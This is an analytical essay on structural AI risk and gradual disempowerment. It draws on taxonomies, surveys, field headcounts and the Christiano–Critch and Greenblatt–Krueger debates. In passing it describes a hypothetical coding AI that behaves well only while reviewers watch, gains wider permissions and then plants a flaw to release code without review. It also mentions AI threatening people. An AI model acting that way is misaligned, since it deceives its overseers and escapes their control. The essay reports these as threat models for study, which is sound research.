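# Why technical alignment researchers often deprioritize structural AI risk

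## What is structural AI risk, and what would it mean to deprioritize it?

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system could not have prevented the harm. It usually comes from competition between companies, rivalry between states, and the incentives inside institutions. The best-known example is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work these institutions needed people to do.

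Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. They train models, supervise them on tasks that people find hard to check, test them for hidden misbehaviour and study their internal workings. Many think AI could end very badly for humanity, but critics complain that they spend little time on structural risk. Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what counts as structural and partly on what kind of neglect the critics mean.

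### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when a fraudster fakes a voice or an attacker turns a drone into a bomb. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, where a person misused the tool or a system failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethics guidelines, punishments and more robust software.

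They instead distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by whether a change in one agent's behaviour could have made the harm much less likely. In a structural case, that change would have left the risk about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the railways before the First World War, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. On one prominent but still disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive fears into a general war.

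AI could steepen the slope in a similar way. If better data collection let one nuclear power track another's hidden missiles, even a defensively minded government might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the war that followed need not involve any AI. Existing pressures can also affect how AI systems behave. When an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

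Incentives were a structural cause of the Uber crash, but it also looks like an accident, or like recklessness, since one company could have left the brake on and probably prevented it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure primarily as a perspective that one can take on any risk. On that reading, one can ask how far changing people's incentives would reduce a particular danger compared with other ways of reducing it, but it makes little sense to ask how much priority "structural risk" deserves. However, the post also identifies some risks that can play out without malice or incompetence. In one of them, capable and well-meaning organizations hand more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive. The disagreement over priorities is mostly about these narrower risks.

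Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, later defined structural risk more formally in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which Dafoe co-authored. The paper groups the dangers of artificial general intelligence by what drives them. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately directs a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes such harm, in a broad sense of "knowing" that includes biases it picked up in training. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that nobody could have averted "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls".

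Later in the same document, they add that no human or AI intends a structural harm, and that its causes develop over a long enough period to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The second condition is doubtful because people may not be able to use that time, and a rivalry that builds for decades can still end in a crisis that lasts a week. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from real friendships, a gradual loss of human control, and dictatorships that surveillance makes permanent. They leave structural risks outside the paper's scope, largely as a matter for new norms and institutions.

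What remains in scope is the daily work of alignment researchers. A model can go wrong because its developers rewarded the wrong thing and it learned to exploit the error, or because it learned a goal that fitted the training data but leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Shah and colleagues' first line of defence is better training, with AI systems helping people to judge work they could not judge alone. Their second line assumes that the training failed and treats the model as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on its access. They describe misalignment as a property of the model, so researchers can assess it by examining the model alone, at least for given inputs. Finding misuse or structural risk requires studying the world around the model, and a laboratory well equipped to examine models may have no tools for that.

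Official classifications divide AI risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society, and the report covers two of them, labour market disruption and threats to personal autonomy. It classes loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a malfunction. A slow handover of power in which nothing malfunctions fits neither category well. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever their cause, so the word is not a safe synonym for "structural".

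### How gradual disempowerment would work

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people. An economy needs workers and customers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a religion or a fashion needs followers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need may matter more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

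The economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labour has taken about 60% of output for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives firms a reason to supply it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and workers moved to others, but AI might take over nearly all cognitive work, including the jobs that displaced workers would have moved into. Households would then no longer earn money through wages, and firms would increasingly produce for whoever or whatever still had money to spend. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would fall behind faster rivals. Expectation alone could speed up this shift, since employers and students have little reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace.

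Culture has had a cruder safeguard. Ideas and customs spread through people, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Many harmful creeds survived anyway, but this limited the damage they could do. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on most of what circulates, a creed could flourish with few human believers and do more damage than was possible before.

The state is the clearest example. A government that raises most of its revenue from people's work has a selfish reason to educate them, keep them healthy and secure their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to such needs. If AI systems did most of the work and the government lived on taxes from AI profits, it would no longer gain financially from educating citizens. Automated police and officials would replace people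 who could have refused an order. Parliament might still sit and elections might still take place, but the government would lose much less by ignoring voters than before.

Something like this already happens in rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. They depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are more instructive because they show that a government can use resource income to keep its citizens comfortable while giving them very little say. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its workers. The comparison therefore supports only a tendency, and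 every oil state has still needed human soldiers and clerks.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using healthy institutions to correct failing ones can shift the problem rather than solve it. If wages collapse, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who live on state payments have lost a source of leverage over the government, and the government has gained one over them, just as its own reasons for serving them weaken. Similarly, asking the state to police AI-made culture gives officials power over what citizens read and hear. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from automation can spend their gains on lobbying and on swaying public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and favourable laws then bring them further gains. All this can happen without a plot, because firms, ministries and individuals each follow their own incentives, and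 every AI system involved may be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider aligning individual systems insufficient, though others dispute this.

They describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing, and growth figures mask the loss. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. A later analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), sets a stricter standard for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and dependence on AI does not by itself establish either condition. The analysis also concedes that deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a moral judgement.

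This argument rests on incentives and historical analogy, and nobody has yet measured the process it describes. It also depends on continued progress in AI, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds throughout the literature on gradual scenarios. The mechanism would stop if progress stopped while employers and governments still needed people for much of their work.

The closest available data concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that were not their own, or actions they would not stand behind. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. We can infer little from this low rate about gradual disempowerment, which the paper,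 which shares two authors with the Kulveit paper, describes as more permanent and more structural. A more relevant finding is that users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A developer who trains on approval could therefore unintentionally increase such behaviour, under a small-scale version of the pressure involved in gradual disempowerment.

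### Takeover by AI, takeover by people, and drift

People often use "loss of control" for three different outcomes. One is a misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control to pursue goals their developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues worry most about this outcome. They imagine a programming system that has learned to get its code accepted rather than to write good code. It behaves well while reviewers are watching, earns wider permissions, and then plants a flaw that lets it release code without review.

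In an AI-enabled human takeover, the AI systems may obey perfectly. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, and automation reduces the number who must cooperate. Aligning AI systems better with the would-be dictator's wishes would make this takeover easier.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents. It places much of the remedy downstream, in how society absorbs AI and provides for people who lose their livelihoods.

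If a country automated its police force, the police systems might turn on the government for purposes of their own. Or a president might order them to arrest the opposition, and they might comply. Or nobody might give such an order, but over thirty years ministers might find that protests no longer worry them. A test for hidden goals could catch the systems in the first case, and building systems that refuse illegal orders or requiring several people to authorize their use would help in the second, but neither measure would do much about the third.

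The outcomes can make one another more likely, since a state that no longer needs its citizens is easier to capture. Still, a researcher who says they work on loss of control and a critic who says that researcher ignores drift can both be right.

### What a low priority can mean

From outside, neglect looks the same whatever its cause: few papers, few jobs, little money. The thinking behind it can differ a great deal.

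Some researchers may think the risk is smaller because they expect voters to notice what is happening, or owners of capital to keep control of their machines. Others may accept that the danger is large but consider it less urgent, because it would arrive later or more slowly than a takeover. The phrase "plenty of time" in DeepMind's definition could encourage that view. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the process also weakens the means of correcting it, so starting late could do more harm than the timeline alone suggests.

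A researcher can also consider structural risk large and pressing but leave it to others. This choice is sound only if someone else works on it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves wanted social scientists and historians to do so, but in 2019 they observed that social scientists, with some exceptions mainly in economics, had been slow to pay attention to AI.

Finally, a researcher may never have considered structural risk. Anyone who learned to sort threats into bad users and faulty systems has no category for a harm that involves neither. Not knowing about it has been harder to excuse since the Kulveit argument appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026, CBS News had brought the argument to general readers in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to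 stop* (2026), though the headline still presented the idea as new to them.

People have a blind spot when they have never considered a risk, as opposed to having weighed it and rejected it. A habit is a priority that people keep out of training, custom or convenience, and it may be correct. A principled reason is one that evidence could overturn and that supports the priority a person actually gives the risk. Three questions help to distinguish blind spots, habits and principled reasons.

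One test of a reason for deprioritizing structural risk is whether evidence could overturn it. Someone who expects institutions to adapt should be able to describe what failure would look like, such as governments becoming less responsive to citizens as revenue from taxing wages falls. If no observation would count as failure, the belief serves some purpose other than predicting what institutions will do.

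A reason can justify putting more work into one risk than another without justifying how much more. Suppose a researcher thinks an AI takeover is twice as likely as permanent drift, and equally bad. That favours work on takeover, but it doesn't by itself justify putting fifty people on takeover for every one on drift. The rest of the gap needs separate support, perhaps from tractability (how much progress an extra unit of effort produces) or neglectedness (how little effort a problem already receives for its size).

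Researchers who set structural risks aside as "too speculative" may not apply that standard consistently. In 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that they had not yet observed models acquiring undesirable long-term goals through faulty generalization, a step toward the takeover they feared most. They worked on the problem anyway, reasoning sensibly that when a harm would be severe, one cannot wait for it to appear. A researcher who accepts that argument for takeover needs more than a lack of observed cases to set gradual disempowerment aside.

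## Do technical alignment researchers really give it low priority?

Critics usually infer a low priority from how few papers and jobs deal with structural risk. Stated views in the field are more mixed. The field's leaders want more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and some specialists think highly of research on how AI systems interact. Headcounts suggest a low priority much more clearly, especially for gradual disempowerment, which very few people seem to work on.

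### What leaders of the field want

The most recent evidence comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. Before the meeting, in February 2026, the organizers asked attendees whether the community should put more or fewer resources into addressing various risks than it does now. Attendees answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and 59 agreed to make their answers public.

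AI-enabled human takeover scored a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover scored a mean of −0.14, just below no change. Views on misaligned takeover differed by how soon respondents expected artificial general intelligence, which the organizers defined as AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer and accounted for almost all of the negative result.

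The organizers also let people name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. If everyone had picked three options at random, each option would have received about 21%, or twelve votes, compared with the roughly nine that technical research received.

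These answers all concern changes from the present allocation. Someone who thinks misaligned takeover is by far the largest danger could still vote for less work on it if they believe most people in the field already work on it. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support and that their answers mainly reflected which seemed most neglected. So the −0.14 does not show that these leaders consider misalignment a minor risk.

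The +0.78 is also poor evidence of support for work on gradual disempowerment. The organizers' example of human takeover was a permanent authoritarian state, and in their memos for the meeting, attendees dwelt on concentrated power and authoritarian entrenchment. Someone can want much more work on coups without wanting any on the slow loss of citizens' economic leverage. Safeguards against a coup would also do little about that loss.

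We also cannot separate the two in the respondents' estimates of overall risk, because the organizers asked for a single figure covering both. The median respondent saw a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. One commenter expected competition between companies and countries to produce superintelligence, and could not see how people would then keep control of it. In that scenario, a structural cause leads to loss of control, so someone who believes it might reasonably work on either the cause or the outcome.

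### The dispute over the survey

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that the organizers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, that of the effective altruism movement and two offices linked to it, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organizers' reading list included memos in which prominent members of the same circle urged more work on human takeover. The organizers then polled the readers and presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. Kulveit guessed that this circle represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

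Kulveit also found the question about resources confusing. Some respondents may have asked for more of everything because they want the whole field to grow. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so those who wanted more resources for work on human takeover had to give something else a lower score. If enough respondents assumed this, the slightly negative score for misaligned takeover is partly a result of that assumption.

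An organizer replied that the agenda and some popular memos had indeed emphasized human takeover, and that some people had answered after reading them. But the organizers had soon started ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of aligned AI did well, while some that the organizers had promoted from the start did less well. The organizer thought many attendees had probably answered before opening the memos, but did not have full data. Another commenter named five schools of thought outside the circle, including one on multi-agent and sociopolitical safety, where the commenter placed Kulveit. An attendee estimated that about half of the five were decently represented at the meeting.

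The reply is fairly convincing about the memos, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who attended, because votes by the same guests cannot show that they represent the field. A simpler problem for judging what technical alignment researchers think is that the respondents were leaders of the wider field. Someone who runs an organization or writes about strategy may see the field's gaps quite differently from someone who trains models.

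### Earlier surveys

In August 2020, 75 of the 135 people invited to take a survey of AI safety and governance researchers responded. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, many systems accidentally learn to seek influence and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure rather than what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence as a result. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI made worse.

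The median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios a combined probability of 50%. The other half included misuse and a large "other" category as well as structural risks. The team counted the scenario of easily measured goals as misalignment, though it looks a lot like gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone seizing it. The 50% is therefore a rough guide to how much structural risk worried these researchers.

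The respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person thought it 70% likely or more, and respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The team also noticed that the scenario of a single hostile system had received far more scrutiny than the other four, even though all five had similar median probabilities, between 10% and 12.5%. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate of that scenario.

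*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports a similar mix of views from later interviews. When describing how AI could cause an existential disaster, interviewees most often mentioned misaligned takeover, but some worried more about instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment and collapsing institutions. The research that most often excited them was interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), tests of a model's behaviour from outside, and governance research. The first two examine models, so interest in structural explanations did not lead to much enthusiasm for technical work on structural risks. The samples and questions differ too much to show whether opinion has changed since 2020.

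### How specialists rate the research

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. For each area they chose, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. They used the same scale to say whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings for each area to get a score out of 25.

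Of the 105 research areas listed, 76 received enough ratings to be scored, and those on groups of interacting AI agents ranked high. Methods for measuring and testing such groups ranked seventh with a score of 18.35, their security ranked eighth with 18.29, and the safety of their interactions ranked eleventh with 17.63. Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30. The only other category with all its areas in the top 30 was tests for specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

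Only six or seven people rated each of the three leading multi-agent areas. O'Brien and colleagues had encouraged everyone to stick to subjects they knew, so these raters were probably multi-agent researchers grading their own field. Specialists in other fields were doing the same, so this didn't necessarily favour multi-agent work. But with so few raters, the ranking is fragile. If one of the seven people who rated the importance of multi-agent security had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have dropped from eighth to about fourteenth.

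A larger difficulty is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and research on social factors, so nobody could vote for work on gradual disempowerment as such. They also defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, which fits an accident or an attack better than a slow loss of influence. The results still show that technical people are willing to look beyond a single model. A laboratory can study collusion between AI agents by running several of them, which is much closer to ordinary alignment work than studying a government or an economy.

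### Where people work

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most useful count of the field. It estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese listed organizations and estimated the number of full-time workers at each from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. If the technical side has kept growing at the 21% a year McAleese found, it would have about 750 people by the end of 2026.

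McAleese assigned each technical organization to one topic, which allows a rough breakdown. Two groups, with 11 people in total, are listed under multi-agent alignment. A third group, with two people, studies the risk that bad arrangements become permanent. The Alignment of Complex Systems group, which led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, has five people and is listed as "interdisciplinary". Even if we count all ten people in that category, the total is 23, or about 4% of the technical field.

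These numbers are uncertain. One commenter noticed that McAleese had always revised past years' figures upwards, and inferred that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. Others found the figures for the big AI companies implausibly small. McAleese also gave each organization a single topic, which hides other work done there. All 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers, for example, although the company has a team that studies societal impacts. In the non-technical half, McAleese separated research from governance and advocacy but did not record which risks people worked on. Some of those 500 must work on structural questions, but the list doesn't show how many. It probably also includes people with little connection to advanced AI. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese put at 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter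 of its work was relevant.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by research agenda instead of by employer. A new category covers work that starts from interactions among many agents, an approach popular with newcomers to the field. The estimated workforces of its six agendas add up to between 40 and 65 people, but the number of individuals is probably lower because several researchers appear under more than one agenda. The reviewers say they were not specialists in most of the topics and spent about two hours on each entry.

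The category is broader than structural risk. One agenda is to train AI systems to fit into good human practices, which is still a way of designing a single system. Researchers on other agendas use game theory to predict how AI agents will bargain, or build tools to audit those agents. *Gradual Disempowerment* appears under an agenda on whose values AI should serve. An estimated 5 to 15 people work on that agenda, most of them apparently on other questions, such as how to represent different cultures. Arb Research also left out policy, strategy and what it calls indirect risk, where much of the remaining structural work would be.

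The careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours separately estimates in *Extreme power concentration* that "a few dozen people" at a handful of organizations work on AI-enabled power concentration, with fewer working on it full time. It treats slow economic change, as well as sudden seizures of power, as part of the problem, so some of these people may be studying much the same process as Kulveit and colleagues.

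| Kind of work | Estimated people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models' behaviour through training | over 500 | Arb Research |
| Interpretability | about 120 | McAleese, adding up organizations |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | about 100 | McAleese, adding up organizations |
| All multi-agent agendas | 40–65, with overlaps | Arb Research |
| AI-enabled power concentration | a few dozen, many part-time | 80,000 Hours |
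| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | McAleese, adding up organizations |

The first row needs some caution because the people who adjust models through training, who work at most of the AI companies, also make the models more useful as products. Arb Research counts them as safety workers only "in some sense". McAleese evidently left most of them out, since 500 of them would make up most of the technical total of 600. With them included, the multi-agent agendas account for less than a tenth of the field. Measured against McAleese's 600, their share is between 7% and 11%, though the two counts are based on different definitions of the field. On any of these figures, multi-agent work is a small minority of technical safety research.

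80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a starker comparison, with about 1,000 people working on alignment and control and only tens on power concentration. The 1,000 is based on McAleese's total for the whole field, which includes 500 people who do non-technical work, some of whom belong on the other side of the comparison. Counting only the 600 technical workers narrows the gap but still leaves more than ten people on technical safety for each one on power concentration.

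### Where the premise holds

The field's leaders do not dismiss the risk of AI-enabled human takeover. At least at the margin, they want more work on it than on misaligned takeover, and 80,000 Hours ranks the two problems as nearly tied. The number of people working on it has not grown to match, whether because the concern is recent or because of funding and hiring. Headcounts also understate what technical researchers contribute, because a method for finding hidden goals in a model could also reveal a secret loyalty to a person.

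Multi-agent safety is a mixed case. It has a few dozen technical researchers at most, but the specialists who know it rate it highly, and enough people have joined for reviewers to give it its own category. A critic could fairly say that the field puts too little effort into it, but it would be harder to argue that the field has overlooked it.

The evidence of low priority is strongest for gradual disempowerment. The group that wrote the main paper on it (Kulveit et al.) has about five people. 80,000 Hours names four organizations where someone might do relevant research, one of which is primarily a funder. 80,000 Hours also treats the subject as an emerging issue, reports disagreement about how serious it is, and says it's unclear what anyone could do about it. Even if the number of researchers were several times higher than these figures suggest, it would be much smaller than the number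 studying model internals.

The headcounts can't show how many alignment researchers have weighed gradual disempowerment against misaligned takeover and put it second. The 2026 respondents were leaders of the wider field, the 2020 survey mixed safety researchers with governance researchers, and O'Brien and colleagues excluded the subject. None of these surveys had technical alignment researchers in particular compare the two risks, so evidence of their reasons has to come from what they have argued in public.

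## Would aligned AI systems take care of structural risks by themselves?

The best-developed public argument for giving structural risk a low priority is that solving alignment would remove most of it. People whose AI systems reliably did what they wanted could have those systems protect their money, their safety and their say in government, as skilfully as any rival's AI would. If that is right, a researcher who works only on alignment is also doing a lot to address gradual disempowerment.

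The argument depends on single-single alignment, in which one AI system reliably does what one person or organization wants. Defenders of the argument usually also assume a low alignment tax, meaning that developers give up little speed, money or capability to align a system. Critics doubt that the tax will be low, and they doubt that people with aligned AI would keep their power even if it were.

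### The strategy-stealing assumption

The idea comes from game theory. In some two-player games, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player in such a game had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if they were second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Paul Christiano (2019) applied this reasoning to competition between people and AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could gain about as much influence with a matching strategy. Their influence must be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

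Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued that people should then expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. The people could be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, then by symmetry no group should do worse than the AI.

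This argument depends on several premises. People must start with most of the resources, because copying an unaligned AI's strategy only preserves their share. The AI's plans must also work for people with different goals. An AI with a fixed goal would probably begin by acquiring money, computers and allies, and people can acquire the same things before deciding what to use them for. People also need AI advisers as capable as the unaligned AI, which alignment research is meant to provide, and they must use those advisers to protect their long-run position.

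Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, pointed out under Christiano's post that relying on strategy-stealing requires a further premise, that holding on to influence gets people most of what they really want. Christiano replied that the post described an assumption one might make for the sake of argument, for example to show that a particular alignment method would lead to an acceptable outcome. Anyone who cites strategy-stealing as a forecast that people will keep their power is therefore claiming more than Christiano did.

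### How copying could fail

The assumption fails most obviously if nobody solves alignment. Unaligned AI would then think better than people, who couldn't copy that advantage. Christiano lists ten other ways the assumption could fail. One is that people are fragile. An AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equally frightening threat to make in return.

People also care about things other than the distant future. Christiano imagines an AI with 1% of the world's resources that spends everything on long-run influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs on it. The AI would then account for about 9% of that spending, so its share could grow roughly ninefold. Christiano considers this a one-time loss, and thinks a majority could recover some of it by taxing those who save the most.

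In the discussion, Christiano added a failure that probably belonged in the post. People might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Even if researchers knew how to align AI, some people might not bother to do it.

Taylor's symmetry argument is also limited to games in which the players divide a fixed total, so that one side's gain is another's loss. Structural harms such as an arms race or a ruined environment shrink the total. Every group could copy its rivals perfectly, keep its original share and still be much worse off.

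### Companies that no longer need people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) is about such collective failures. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever people or systems carry out its steps. Andrew Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is leading. Sometimes it is easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

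In Critch's main story, about a "production web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms begin trading mainly with one another, faster than banks or regulators can follow. Consumers get cheap goods, so nobody can make a legal case against the firms. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

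Critch tells three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third the banks automate instead of being left behind. All three end the same way, because competition rewards whichever firm removes the next slow human step. So aligning or shutting down one company might change very little.

Christiano objected in the comments that Critch had not explained why shareholders end up with nothing. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate, trade quickly and invest heavily, but for its owners, and would hand over the proceeds when they asked. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity. An aligned chief executive could also explain to the board where things were heading.

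Critch answered that the board would have given up those conversations. At first the automated chief executive meets the directors regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to stop holding them, even if it warns that its decisions will drift. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may even forbid one.

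Christiano saw it as a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, with each decision falling slightly short. A system with a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right has almost no chance of getting a million decisions all right.

Their disagreement was partly about what "aligned" means. If it means that a system never drifts from what its owner would want on reflection, Christiano is right that the production web requires misalignment, but the claim that alignment prevents it is then partly true by definition. Companies could sell systems that fall well short of that standard and still please their customers. If "aligned" means only that a system follows instructions and doesn't deceive anyone, Critch's board gets what it asked for and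 still loses control.

Their other disagreement was about how fast firms that looked after people would lose ground. Christiano thought it would happen very slowly. If the average saver saved 99% of income and one group saved only 95%, Christiano estimated that the group's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. On the simplest model, in which wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is smaller, a little under a third. Critch agreed that keeping people alive would be cheap in the long run, but worried about an early period in which firms with no aim except growth quickly overtake the rest.

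To explain how this could happen, Critch suggested that the growth-minded parts of rival societies might cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for a concrete example, and asked why American widget makers would share their methods freely with Chinese ones when firms that sold their methods would do better. Critch replied that automated firms might strike deals that benefited both sides. Christiano's argument is stronger here, because Critch's reply doesn't explain why firms would be better at striking such deals than governments with equally good AI.

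Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on the economics of advanced AI, added that governments would step in. A few powers produce much of the world's output, and they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly told them they were about to die, they would have strong reasons to agree on a slowdown and enough power to enforce it. Shulman granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

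Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing each other into human extinction this century, and at most about 3% on a single power taking over the world. Another commenter imagined governments handing military decisions to AI systems that were loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems would sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, and a war would then escalate too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, and expected a capable AI to foresee the danger. His reply depends on the systems being competent as well as loyal, so alignment alone doesn't rule the scenario out.

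Critch also argued that because technology companies already want their systems to do what they are told, one more researcher would do more good working on how AI-assisted companies and countries bargain. Christiano expected imperfect alignment to be the main difficulty in preserving human values, and alignment research to be the easiest way to reduce it. Critch made clear that he was addressing newcomers choosing a field, not asking Christiano to quit alignment.

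### A race between two groups

A similar dispute broke out in 2025, after Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper on gradual disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, doubted that this was plausible if developers could align individual systems at little extra cost. In his view, people own capital, and cheap, skilful AI representatives could defend it for them. Shareholders and directors want to keep their power and would vote accordingly, without needing a grand agreement. They could also ask an AI how a proposed change in governance would affect them. Greenblatt argued that letting AI make the decisions is fine because "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits".

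David Krueger, an AI professor and one of the paper's co-authors, thought this greatly overestimated the good sense of institutions. Krueger expected AI to worsen the corruption and coordination failures that are already common, and offered a simple model of the problem. Groups A and B each consist of people and their AI. Each group decides whether its people will stay in charge for the next week, and whichever group has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same, provided they are sure to stay in charge.

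Krueger predicted that A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power. B's AI can choose only plans that keep B's people in charge, while A's AI can choose any plan, so B can never do better than A. B does worse if keeping people in charge rules out the best plan, and when the winner takes everything, even a small disadvantage means B does not survive.

Greenblatt asked why only one group could survive, and changed the model. B now wants its people to control as many resources as possible in expectation, and doesn't insist on certainty. A wants AI systems descended from its own to have power. Instead of starting level with A, B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, so that a trivial disadvantage can't decide every contest.

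If researchers have solved alignment, B's AI can seek power in the same way as A's. It lets people decide later what to do with the resources and uses a tiny fraction of them to keep people alive, which puts B at almost no disadvantage. B starts ahead half the time, so it wins almost half the time even in a winner-takes-all contest.

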